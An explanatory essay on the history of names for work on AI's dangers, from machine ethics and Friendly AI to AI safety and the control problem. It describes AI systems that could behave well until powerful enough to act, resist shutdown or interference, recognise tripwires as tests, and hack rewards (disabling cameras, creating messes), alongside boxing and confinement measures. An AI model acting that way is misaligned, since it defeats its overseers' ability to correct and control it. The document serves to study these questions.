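# Ethics, safety, preparedness: how the field concerned with AI's dangers has named its work

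## What the name of a research field can settle in advance

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people once believed required human thought, such as holding a conversation, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Since about 2000, researchers, companies and governments have worked on the harm such software might do, and have given this work several names. AI ethics usually means research and policy on unfair decisions, loss of privacy and other harms that AI does to people and groups. AI safety broadly means preventing any harm from AI, though many people use the term only for harm from the most capable systems. AI alignment is the narrower task of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. AI security deals with hostile people who use, steal or attack AI systems. Preparedness means spotting dangerous abilities early and having safeguards and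 plans ready for them.

In a simple account of these names, people who worried about AI first spoke of ethics, with biased or intrusive programs in mind. As the programs grew more capable, they began to fear losing control of them and spoke of safety. Lately they have turned to preparedness, because they think powerful AI will come anyway and society should be ready for it. Checking this account against events requires a way to compare the names on equal terms.

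### Frames, and four questions to ask of a name

In communication research, Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so that an audience comes away with a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war presented foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

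A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman observes that before the first American war with Iraq, news coverage presented two remedies, either war now or sanctions now with war probably later. It hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because politicians of both parties had tacitly agreed not to argue for it.

Entman also retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. Only 22 percent chose it among other subjects, who read the same options worded as deaths (400 certain to die, or a one-third chance that nobody would). The experiment is strong evidence that wording can change a choice when the facts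 stay the same. It is weaker evidence about names such as "AI ethics" and "AI security", because people who use different names are often talking about different facts as well.

A single term can convey a whole frame. Entman takes this point from the sociologist William Gamson, whose example is "affirmative action". Once most people use such a term, a speaker who avoids it may lose credibility or puzzle the audience.

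Three of Entman's four parts apply to AI unchanged: what counts as harm, where the cause lies, and what response the situation calls for. The fourth, moral judgement, has to be split. Part of it belongs with the question of harm, since anyone who calls an outcome a harm has already judged it. The rest is blame, which depends on what somebody could have done otherwise. Judging an AI company or a government therefore depends on whether one believes people can keep AI within limits they choose, so the fourth question is controllability.

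Controllability can refer to a single system or to AI development as a whole, and the two senses are easy to confuse. A single system is controllable if its operators can correct it, restrict it and switch it off. AI development is controllable if governments, companies and the public can decide which systems anyone builds, and how fast. Two people can therefore both say that AI is "hard to control" and mean nearly opposite things. One may think that engineers can control each system but that no government can slow the competition between companies, and so will want money for engineering and for coping with whatever comes. The other may think that nobody knows how to control a very capable system but that states could forbid people to build one, and so will ask for a ban.

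### What the words meant before AI

Engineers had a working definition of safety long before anyone applied the word to AI. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), in its guide to the safety of electronic systems, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, including injury caused by damage to property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a slightly wider definition that counts harm to property or the environment even when no one is hurt.

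The IEC guide illustrates the method with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers first ask what could go wrong, and find that a cleaner might lift the cover while the blade is turning. They therefore require that when the cover rises 5 millimetres, the motor must cut out and the blade must stop within a second. Then they ask how reliably this has to work, which depends on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputated hand) and how often anyone lifts the cover. The guide assigns the blade the second of the standard's four levels of reliability.

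Everyone involved agrees from the start that a severed hand is a harm, so nearly all the effort goes into likelihood. A value judgement remains all the same. No calculation tells an engineer which level of risk is acceptable, and Fearnley and Habli note that the answer changes with the industry and the application. (They go on to argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep in AI, a gradual widening to milder harms and to new kinds of harm.)

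Security presupposes an adversary. The IEC standard does not cover precautions against "unauthorized persons", so a manufacturer could follow it fully and still leave the machine open to a saboteur. But *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably by context. It proposed sorting risks by whether they are malicious or accidental, and by whether they arise in the system or in its environment (summarised in Karanikas, 2018). On this scheme, security risks are malicious and come from the environment, while safety risks are accidental and come from the system. The two aims can also conflict. Karanikas mentions the locked cockpit door, which keeps out hijackers but can also keep out a pilot who needs to get back in.

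Some safety engineers reject the division by intent because an exploding chemical plant does the same damage whoever or whatever set it off. Not every language draws the line, either. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. It compares a policy aimed only at misuse of AI to worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring the state of the airplane. A harder case, unforeseen in the older scheme, is an AI system that pursues a goal its makers never intended and works around their attempts to stop it. This looks like an accident because nobody has attacked from outside, yet the sensible defences (restricted access, constant monitoring) are much the same as those against an intruder.

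Applied ethics uses moral philosophy to ask what people ought to do in particular practices, such as medicine and war, and who is responsible when they do wrong. A safety engineer normally takes a machine's purpose as given and looks for a way to run it at tolerable risk. A medical ethicist may ask whether doctors should use the machine at all, whether the patient agreed, and who gains from it at whose expense. Applied ethics has no equivalent of the IEC's four levels of reliability, and two ethicists can agree on every fact about a treatment and still disagree about whether it is fair. This openness helps ethicists notice harms that nobody has measured, but it frustrates engineers who need a specification.

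The term "preparedness" comes from emergency management, where it was originally one job among several. *Emergency Management*, a course text for American officials, divides the work into four phases. Mitigation reduces the chance or the effects of a disaster, for instance by keeping new houses off a floodplain. Preparedness involves writing plans, training staff and gathering equipment. Response covers the disaster and its immediate aftermath, and recovery lasts until life is normal or nearly normal again. According to the text, American emergency managers had concentrated on preparedness since the Second World War at the expense of the other three phases. Later guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, *Five Key Areas of Emergency Management*, adds prevention and protection and treats preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, training and exercises.

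The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) separates preparedness from prevention more sharply. UNDRR's *Prevention* gives dams, building rules for earthquake zones and vaccination as examples of ways to avoid harm altogether. Its *Preparedness* (2017) gives examples that help only if a disaster happens, such as contingency plans, stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and field exercises.

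The sociologist Andrew Lakoff traces how this one phase grew into a general outlook on danger. In an essay for the American Social Science Research Council, written after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Lakoff starts with cold war planners such as Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of nuclear war to find out where the country was vulnerable. Emergency managers borrowed the technique for floods and earthquakes. When the US government founded FEMA in the late 1970s, it merged the two traditions into "all-hazards planning", in which officials build capacities that serve in any disaster and spend less effort on assessing particular threats. The planners' maxim was that disaster is "not a question of if, but when". Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, adds that preparedness becomes prominent at the limits of insurance, for events whose probability nobody can calculate.

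A major hurricane was already one of the Department of Homeland Security's 15 planning scenarios when Katrina struck. When the response failed anyway, Lakoff observes, officials had no need to doubt preparedness as an approach, since they could blame poor execution and call for more preparedness. They could ask about evacuation plans, the electrical grid and spare hospital capacity. The poverty rate and the number of people without health insurance did not count as measures of readiness, although poverty may have done much to turn the storm into a catastrophe.

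Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, compares three ways of acting on an uncertain future. Precaution means acting on an identified threat, even if the science is unsettled, to halt it before the damage becomes irreversible. Preemption means acting before a definite threat has formed, as the United States said it was doing when it adopted that doctrine in 2002. Preparedness means keeping an event's effects from disrupting the life people want to protect, without trying to stop the event itself. Anderson's examples of precaution include moratoriums on new technologies. Considering a moratorium means asking whether to build something at all, and a planner who treats powerful AI purely as a matter for preparedness has already passed over that question.

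Real programs rarely follow only one of the three logics. Anderson's own example of preparedness, British emergency planning after the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, includes detecting and preventing emergencies as well as handling them. The logics are best treated as elements to look for within a policy.

### One hospital, four descriptions

Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank its emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The program learned from ten years of the hospital's records. One night it puts a man with a failing heart near the bottom of the list, and he dies in the waiting room.

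An ethicist might begin by asking who the man was. Suppose he came from a poor district whose patients had for years received less attention from doctors. The program would have learned from the doctors' records to treat such patients as less urgent. The harm is then unequal treatment, which also affects other patients from the district, including those who survive the wait. The causes are past practice and the managers' decision to buy the program without checking for this. The ethicist regards the situation as controllable and the managers as answerable, because they could have refused the program and can still withdraw it. They could compare rankings between groups, give the family an explanation, let patients challenge their place, or scrap the program. Comparing groups can miss an error that affects all patients equally.

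A safety engineer counts the death as the harm, whoever the patient was. Under the IEC guide, a decision-support tool is safety-related if its errors affect safety, so this program would qualify. The engineer looks for the cause in the specification, the software, a faulty sensor or a nurse who typed the wrong blood pressure. Control can only be partial because, according to the guide, nobody can in practice find every way a complex electronic system might fail. The engineer therefore adds barriers around the program, such as a second measurement, an alarm, or a rule that a nurse sees every patient with chest pain whatever the program's ranking. If the engineer's target is an average error rate, the hospital can meet it while one district bears most of the errors. The engineer is also unlikely to ask whether patients agreed to any of this.

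A security specialist wants to know whether and how someone tampered with the records. The harm might include stolen patient files as well as the death, and the cause is an attacker who found a weak point. In this view, the hospital has control until someone takes it away, so the remedies are tighter access, logs of every change and, if there is a culprit, calling the police. If the program did exactly what its makers built it to do, the investigation closes, even though the man died.

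The emergency planner cares least about what causes a failure. The planner assumes that the program will eventually fail or go offline, through a bug, an attack or a flooded basement, and tries to keep the department working when it does. Because the planner does not count on controlling the program, the preparations are to stock paper forms, train nurses to rank patients by hand, and arrange for a neighbouring hospital to take the overflow. These measures would help during a breakdown but would do little about a program that misjudges two or three patients a week, since nobody would call that an emergency. The planner would also have no professional reason to ask why people from the poor district arrive so ill, or whether the hospital needs the program at all.

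A hospital could act on all four descriptions, but with one committee and a limited budget it would probably act on some before others. The committee's title would have some effect on who sat on it and where they looked first.

A field's name does not logically limit the work done under it. A safety engineer can compare error rates between districts, and an ethicist can ask for an emergency drill. Entman cautions that a frame need not contain all four parts and that its presence in a text does not guarantee any effect on readers. According to the entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, the word's meaning may change completely in a compound such as "safety belt", and "AI safety" is also a compound. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses "preparedness" for a policy that includes safeguards before a model's release, some of which a disaster planner would call prevention.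 To learn what people meant by a name, one has to look at what they studied, funded and prohibited while using it.

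## From machine ethics and Friendly AI to safety engineering, 2000 to 2014

Between 2000 and 2014, a few philosophers and computer scientists proposed four names for the task of making capable machines behave well: machine ethics, Friendly AI, AI safety engineering and the control problem. They disagreed mainly about where control should come from.

### Machines that reason about right and wrong

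Machine ethics was an attempt to build machines that make moral decisions, such as a program that works out for itself whether to press a reluctant patient. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson were among its founders. In *Machine Ethics*, they distinguish it from ethics for the people who use machines, such as a code of conduct for hospital managers.

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has precautions built into its design, such as an airliner's warning that the ground is near or a cash machine's limit on daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to many kinds of situation and resolves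 conflicts between them reasonably. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentions and free will, like a normal adult. Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, because he thought full agents might never exist and to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little".

The Andersons showed how an explicit agent might calculate. Under the simplest utilitarian theory, a program multiplies three numbers for each person an action affects: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2), its duration in days, and its probability. It then adds the results. Suppose an action has an even chance of giving one person a day of intense pleasure (2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1) but will certainly give a second person two days of mild displeasure (−1 × 2 × 1 = −2). The total is −1, so the program would choose to do nothing.

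The Andersons thought this theory too crude, because it can sacrifice one person's rights for other people's gain. Their own program dealt with whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again. They scored each option by how far it would satisfy or violate three duties: to respect the patient's choice, to avoid harm and to do good. A learning program then looked for a general rule in cases on which medical ethicists already agreed.

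Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made the practical argument for such machines in *Why Machine Ethics?*. Hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, contribute to a complex system, and perhaps none of them can foresee how it will respond to a new situation. Driverless trains were already common at airports. If one runs out of control towards a fork, with five workers on one track and a child on the other, there is no time to ask a person which way to steer it. Allen and colleagues concluded that such machines must be "self-governing". Wallach and Allen later wrote *Moral Machines* (2009). According to the encyclopedia entry *Machine ethics*, Oxford University Press advertised it as the first book on the challenge of building artificial moral agents.

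Machine ethicists therefore wanted control to come from the machine's own judgement, but they did not mean to hand over every decision. Moor pointed out that a person could reasonably refuse to let a robot choose their next meal, even if it was competent to do so. He thought disaster relief was a better job for a robot, and that after Hurricane Katrina a machine might have decided whom to help first more competently and fairly than the officials did. Allen and colleagues added that if artificial moral agents proved too hard to develop or manage, people would have to intervene more in computers' decisions. They dismissed the idea that robots might enslave or exterminate humanity.

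### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky took seriously the risk that AI could exterminate humanity. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first planned to build safe advanced AI itself (Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, however far their abilities grow. He thought the most likely scenario was that a machine would redesign itself, very quickly become vastly more intelligent than people, and acquire almost unlimited physical power.

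Yudkowsky compared two kinds of caution about a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that AI designers should be cautious like the engineer and assume that the machine improves within weeks or hours, that they themselves make philosophical mistakes, that nobody can switch the machine off and that AIs "cannot be forcibly constrained". Any method that depends on the machine being stupid or misinformed will fail once it is intelligent and well informed.

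Yudkowsky planned around a scenario that other people found far-fetched because the stakes were so large. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1 percent chance that a machine will have power over billions of lives deserves as much weight as the certainty that a traffic computer will have power over a few million. He did not accept strict arithmetic as a moral theory, but he thought the comparison was fair.

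If outside restraint will fail, an AI has to want the right things from the start. Yudkowsky wrote that once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost", and that a programmer who thinks in terms of "controlling" it has misunderstood the job. Programmers would still install safeguards, such as protection against radiation that corrupts the AI's memory, and a Friendly AI would see the need for these and help build them.

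Yudkowsky wanted a system that aims to learn what people value, so that it can correct its programmers' errors. He did not think a list of prohibitions would work. To show how the system might handle moral disagreement, he imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a machine with the same goal only has to find out which side is safer. Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting real issue that people argue about on purely practical grounds. His later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. Burden notes that the proposal left open how much agreement is enough, and that Yudkowsky now regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete.

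Work on AI's dangers was never clearly separate from machine ethics. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about self-improving AI but still said they were looking for "a machine ethics".

### Yampolskiy's case for engineering

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wanted a different name and a different profession. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, chose the subtitle "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", although in the text he asks only that engineering supplement the philosophy. His argument has these steps:

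1. Most publications on machine ethics are purely philosophical. Their authors repeat that machines need ethics and dispute whether it should be Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish, which gives a misleading impression that plenty of people are working on safety.
2. Ethical norms are not universal, so nobody could pick a "correct" code that satisfied humanity as a whole.
3. A machine that behaved as morally as a human being would sometimes behave immorally, and people should not accept that from something they designed.
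4. What people need, therefore, is machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", and a field of AI safety engineering to produce them.
5. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can solve problems of any kind and improve itself, could outcompete people at everything and leave humanity open to extinction. Research that might lead to it is unethical, and review boards like those for medical experiments should be able to deny it funds or ban it. Work on controlling AGI could be exempt.
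6. Machines should have no rights. They cannot feel pain, or engineers can design them not to, and machines that could vote and copy themselves would soon outvote people.

The engineering would begin with confinement, sealing a machine off so that it can exchange only authorised information with the world. Its keepers would ask it "safe questions", which people could have answered without its help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each needing about three years of work, and no reason to prefer either. The scientist asks the machine which to try first. The reply needs only one bit, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden message. If the machine picks the wrong cure, the right one arrives three years late, but that could just as well have happened if the scientist had tossed a coin.

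Confinement would not help with a machine that designs its own successors. Yampolskiy's "grand challenge" was to build a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of rounds of redesign, ideally with each version producing a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. He acknowledged that this might be impossible, since a single bug would invalidate every guarantee.

### Does engineering remove the value judgement?

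People disagree about laws as well as ethics, and legislators often have to settle a moral dispute to write a law. Yampolskiy's best defence is a long quotation from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people and robots can trade and keep the peace while wanting quite different things, as long as they share a law that both accept. Agreeing on a law is easier than agreeing on a whole morality, but somebody still has to decide what the law protects.

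Safety raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. An industry can learn from long experience what risk to accept from a rotating blade. The decision is much harder for a confined AI that might cure cancer but might also escape, because people would have to weigh lives saved against a chance of extinction that nobody can measure. Yampolskiy came close to conceding this in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's institute.) He told Muehlhauser that the best anyone could hope for was a system that is probably safe. Muehlhauser replied with a question that requires a very large value judgement, namely whether the risk could be small enough to be worth running, especially if rivals were about to switch on something worse.

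Yampolskiy's own paper draws repeatedly on ethics. He condemns AGI research partly because an AGI might be conscious and suffer, but a page or so later he denies machines rights, arguing that they cannot suffer. He also wants the experts who vet safe questions to know the latest developments in machine ethics.

Two of his criticisms are also misdirected. He says nobody needs "Full Ethical Agents", but Moor had already advised against aiming for them. He also says human behaviour sets too low a standard, but machine ethicists had raised that worry themselves. Allen and colleagues raised it about a proposed test in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's, and tries to identify the machine's.

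Yampolskiy makes a better argument in the interview, one that does not depend on moral disagreement. He says that people who let machines judge them will be unable to take the power back and will have no way to punish a machine that judges wrongly. His example is a military drone that finds possible targets by itself but leaves the decision to fire to a person. Somebody still makes the moral judgement, but others can question, overrule or prosecute that person. This is a substantial reason to prefer his approach, whatever one calls it.

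Seven years earlier, Allen and colleagues had argued against treating AI as an ordinary product. If a toaster catches fire, nobody blames the toaster, and its designers can make the next one safer. But a complex autonomous system can do harm in ways its designers never foresaw, so it has to recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly, which requires "something more than traditional product safety". If engineers treat ethics as just another set of constraints, their machine will behave inoffensively only in the situations they predicted. The Andersons held that moral disagreement, such as the dispute over abortion, does not make every moral view equally correct, and that a program can start with the cases on which experts agree.

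The machine ethicists' answer is convincing for the runaway train, which has to act before anyone can be asked, but less so for the drone, which can usually wait for an operator.

Muehlhauser regarded the two approaches as complementary. He argued that constraints might be enough for the limited systems of the time, but that a fully autonomous general intelligence would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that constraints would not hold such a machine, but he did not think shared goals would either, because human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and nobody could verify that a more intelligent mind was still following them. He compared the machine to people who grow up religious and reason their way out of it. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, replied that human minds are messy, whereas a machine built to pursue a definite final goal would have no reason to think the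 goal irrational. By the end Yampolskiy saw no permanent, fully safe option and thought safety engineering could only delay the trouble.

### Bostrom's control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, included both approaches in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "control problem" starts from a familiar difficulty in business, that employees may have other plans than carrying out their employer's wishes. In an AI project, this difficulty arises between the sponsor and the developers, and a new version of it arises between the developers and their machine. The developers cannot resolve the new version by watching how the machine behaves, because a machine with bad aims could behave well until it was strong enough to act on them.

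Bostrom divides the possible remedies in two. Capability control limits what a system can do. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* lists his main methods:

- boxing, which cuts the system's contact with the world to a minimum;
- incentives, which make cooperation pay;
- stunting, which restricts its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which shut it down if a hidden test catches it crossing some boundary.

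Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, and is close to what researchers soon began to call value alignment. Developers could write the values in directly or give the system goals so modest that it has little reason to interfere with much. They could also give it a method for working out what people value, as Yudkowsky had proposed, or start from a mind with decent motives and make it more intelligent.

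Capability control and motivation selection both have serious weaknesses. A boxed or stunted machine is less useful, and someone less careful may meanwhile build an unrestricted one, so capability control is a temporary measure. Motivation selection could last, but small mistakes in a goal may be disastrous. Burden retells Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose task is to make one million paperclips and then shut down. Because it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, it has a reason to keep counting, in the extreme case by turning the planet into counting equipment, and to stop anyone who tries to interfere. Bostrom wanted control methods in place before a machine became superintelligent because, according to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), it might be impossible to restrain afterwards.

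Critics doubted that control would be so hard. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, called it an engineering problem and said that if people dislike what an AI decides, they will reprogram it, as they always have. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting off the electricity. Both objections assume that people will notice the trouble while they can still act, which Bostrom disputes. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, accepts that some risk exists but thinks it is rational to assume that people will solve the control problem. He also thinks it is wrong to delay the benefits of AI out of fear of a very improbable disaster. His conclusion depends on how probable the disaster is, and neither he nor Bostrom had data on that.

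### Control of the machine and control of its development

Machine ethics and Friendly AI both put control inside the machine, but machine ethicists expected to be able to correct mistakes. Moor wrote that if a robot judged badly, people could repair or reprogram it. Machine ethicists could therefore begin with one medical dilemma and learn as they went, while Yudkowsky wanted specialists to solve the whole problem before anyone built a machine that posed it. Yampolskiy put control outside the machine and wanted practising computer scientists, with their own journals and conferences, to take over from philosophers. Bostrom's term does not specify where control should be, which may have made it easier for people from either side to use.

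Hardly anyone in these debates expected to control the development of AI as a whole. Allen and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems were coming "whether we like it or not". The Andersons offered machine ethics as a more realistic course than giving up dangerous technologies, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000. Yudkowsky's list of policies marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support for some projects with a plus. Yampolskiy proposed bans, but he told Muehlhauser that he did not expect to persuade the world. He thought that holding technology down to the level of the Amish or North Korea was neither practical nor desirable, and that the first AGI might come out of somebody's garage. The belief that powerful AI will come anyway was thus already common in the 2000s, although the simple account of the names assigns it to the recent turn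 to preparedness.

The same account puts the first two names in the wrong order, at least for this group of researchers. Yudkowsky was writing about loss of control in 2001, and Yampolskiy proposed replacing ethics with safety in 2013, before the AI ethics field of the later 2010s existed. The ethics Yampolskiy objected to was a plan to give machines moral judgement, which had little to do with unfair lending programs or intrusive cameras.

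Machine ethicists sometimes noticed the harms that later occupied AI ethics. Near the end of a drive from Texas to California, Colin Allen had his credit card refused at a petrol pump. The card company's computer had flagged a purchase so far from home as suspicious, and he had to phone a human employee to get the block removed. Allen and colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation in the same way. They wanted the machine to make better moral decisions, whereas a later AI ethicist might have asked who was answerable for the refusal and how the family could appeal.

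## AI safety and AI alignment become research names, 2014 to 2022

By 2014, Yampolskiy and Bostrom had written at length about the danger of superintelligent machines, but had given AI developers little to test in a laboratory. Over the next eight years, some of their concerns became ordinary research topics in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or by trial and error. Researchers called this work AI safety or AI alignment, and often disagreed about how much each name covered.

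### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. A week later, leading researchers from universities and companies had signed an open letter, as Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the businessman Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research along the lines of the letter, saying that "AI safety is important".

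The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "safety" or "alignment". Almost anyone could agree with its aim, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed it along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers on neural networks. Another signatory, Oren Etzioni, argued in 2016 that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

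In its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge divided the letter's signatories into "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers". It named three safety researchers, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. In January 2015, "AI safety researchers" could still mean the small group that worried about superintelligence, as opposed to the scientists who built AI.

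*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), a longer document by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, accompanied the letter. It listed unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and machine ethics among the subjects that needed work soon. It also proposed four topics for engineers: verification (whether a system meets its formal requirements), validity (whether those are the right requirements), security (how to keep intruders from manipulating the system) and control (whether people can still correct the system once it is running).

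The difference between verification and validity explains much of what came later. To verify a design, an engineer proves a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof doesn't help if φ is false or ψ is a mistake, and these are problems of validity. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy this requirement perfectly by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

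The second half of the document applies these themes to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell and his co-authors compared research on such machines to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. They did not claim that the machines were likely.

### A cleaning robot and five kinds of accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did more than any other paper to give "AI safety" a meaning in machine learning. It was published in June 2016 by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and comes to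 do whatever earns more of it.

The first two kinds of accident happen when the designer rewards the wrong thing. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, since the vase does not affect the reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but cannot list everything else that might break. Penalizing any difference between the room's present state and its original state would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing the room. Amodei and colleagues considered instead comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box.

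They called the second kind reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its cameras, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. In a similar earlier case with real hardware, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and it produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

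In the third case the designer knows what good work looks like but cannot practically check it often. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask the staff about every object. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing a learning system its true reward only occasionally, so that it has to find signs of success that are easier to check and learn when to trust them. They suggested first testing this on a standard exercise such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10 percent of attempts, to see whether the system could learn nearly as well as usual.

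The last two problems come from the learning process. A robot has to experiment to find better ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Programmers can protect a robot helicopter with a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but nobody could write down every such rule for a system that runs a power grid. The other problem is that a robot may meet conditions unlike those it learned in. A robot that learned on factory floors may use chemicals that ruin an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. This is dangerous because a learning system is often as confident in strange conditions as in familiar ones.

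Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated older fears. Bostrom's paperclip machine, which can never stop counting, is an example of a badly specified objective. His tripwires reappear as deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would not exploit, although Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognize them as tests. They also pointed out that a machine whose reward depends on a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. But they thought talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and they described MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community" that had done little work on modern machine learning.

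The translation changed the answers to three of the four questions about a frame. Smaller harms now counted too. The cause of harm was a designer's mistake, which sounds less like science fiction than a machine with its own plans does. A graduate student could try the remedy, starting with experiments in a simulated room full of vases.

Small accidents are useful to engineers because they reveal a fault while there is still time to fix it. But Bostrom feared a machine that would behave well until nobody could stop it, and experiments on whether a robot avoids breaking a vase are weak evidence about that danger. Amodei and colleagues conceded that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge. Their paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", used "safety" to cover accidents of any size, but classed privacy, fairness, security and the deliberate abuse of AI as related problems outside that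 subject.

Others later challenged that limit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues broadened "safety" to include the monitoring of systems and their wider effects on society. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases, looking for aspects of the harm that existing frameworks neglect. The 2016 scheme sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it does not obviously cover an accident that happens because a hospital manager bought an unsuitable program.

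### Was the breadth a strategy?

The AI researcher David Krueger believes that people chose the broad meaning of "AI safety" for tactical reasons. A community worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015, he writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), to make its concern respectable by including work such as keeping driverless cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. In his account, the tactic partly worked but diluted the term, and people then popularised "AI existential safety" to recover the original meaning. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI institute, his fellow director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

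Krueger was close to these events, and Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed comments on their paper. He also prefers the term "existential safety" for his own work, so he has a stake in this history. His date is too late for the origin of the name, which Yampolskiy had used in 2013, but it fits when machine learning researchers took it up. Amodei and colleagues gave a different motive from the one he described, saying that experiments on current systems were likely to be useful against many risks, both near and distant. They could have believed this and also welcomed the respectability, but the paper does not show whether they did.

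There is better evidence that others in this community thought tactically about words. In about 2017 an essayist urged it to replace "AI risk" with "AI accidents", arguing that "AI risk" makes newcomers think of killer superintelligence and dismiss it. "Accidents" suggests a scale that starts with things people have seen, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 or an algorithm that has learned racial bias. Further along the scale is a household robot that is told to "cook something for dinner" and cooks the cat, and at the far end is the paperclip machine. In the essayist's view, sceptics and worriers would then disagree only about how far the scale extends, and officials could discuss the far end without embarrassment because it would already be on the agenda. The essayist added that engineers talk about preventing car accidents and bridge collapses rather than about "bridge risk".

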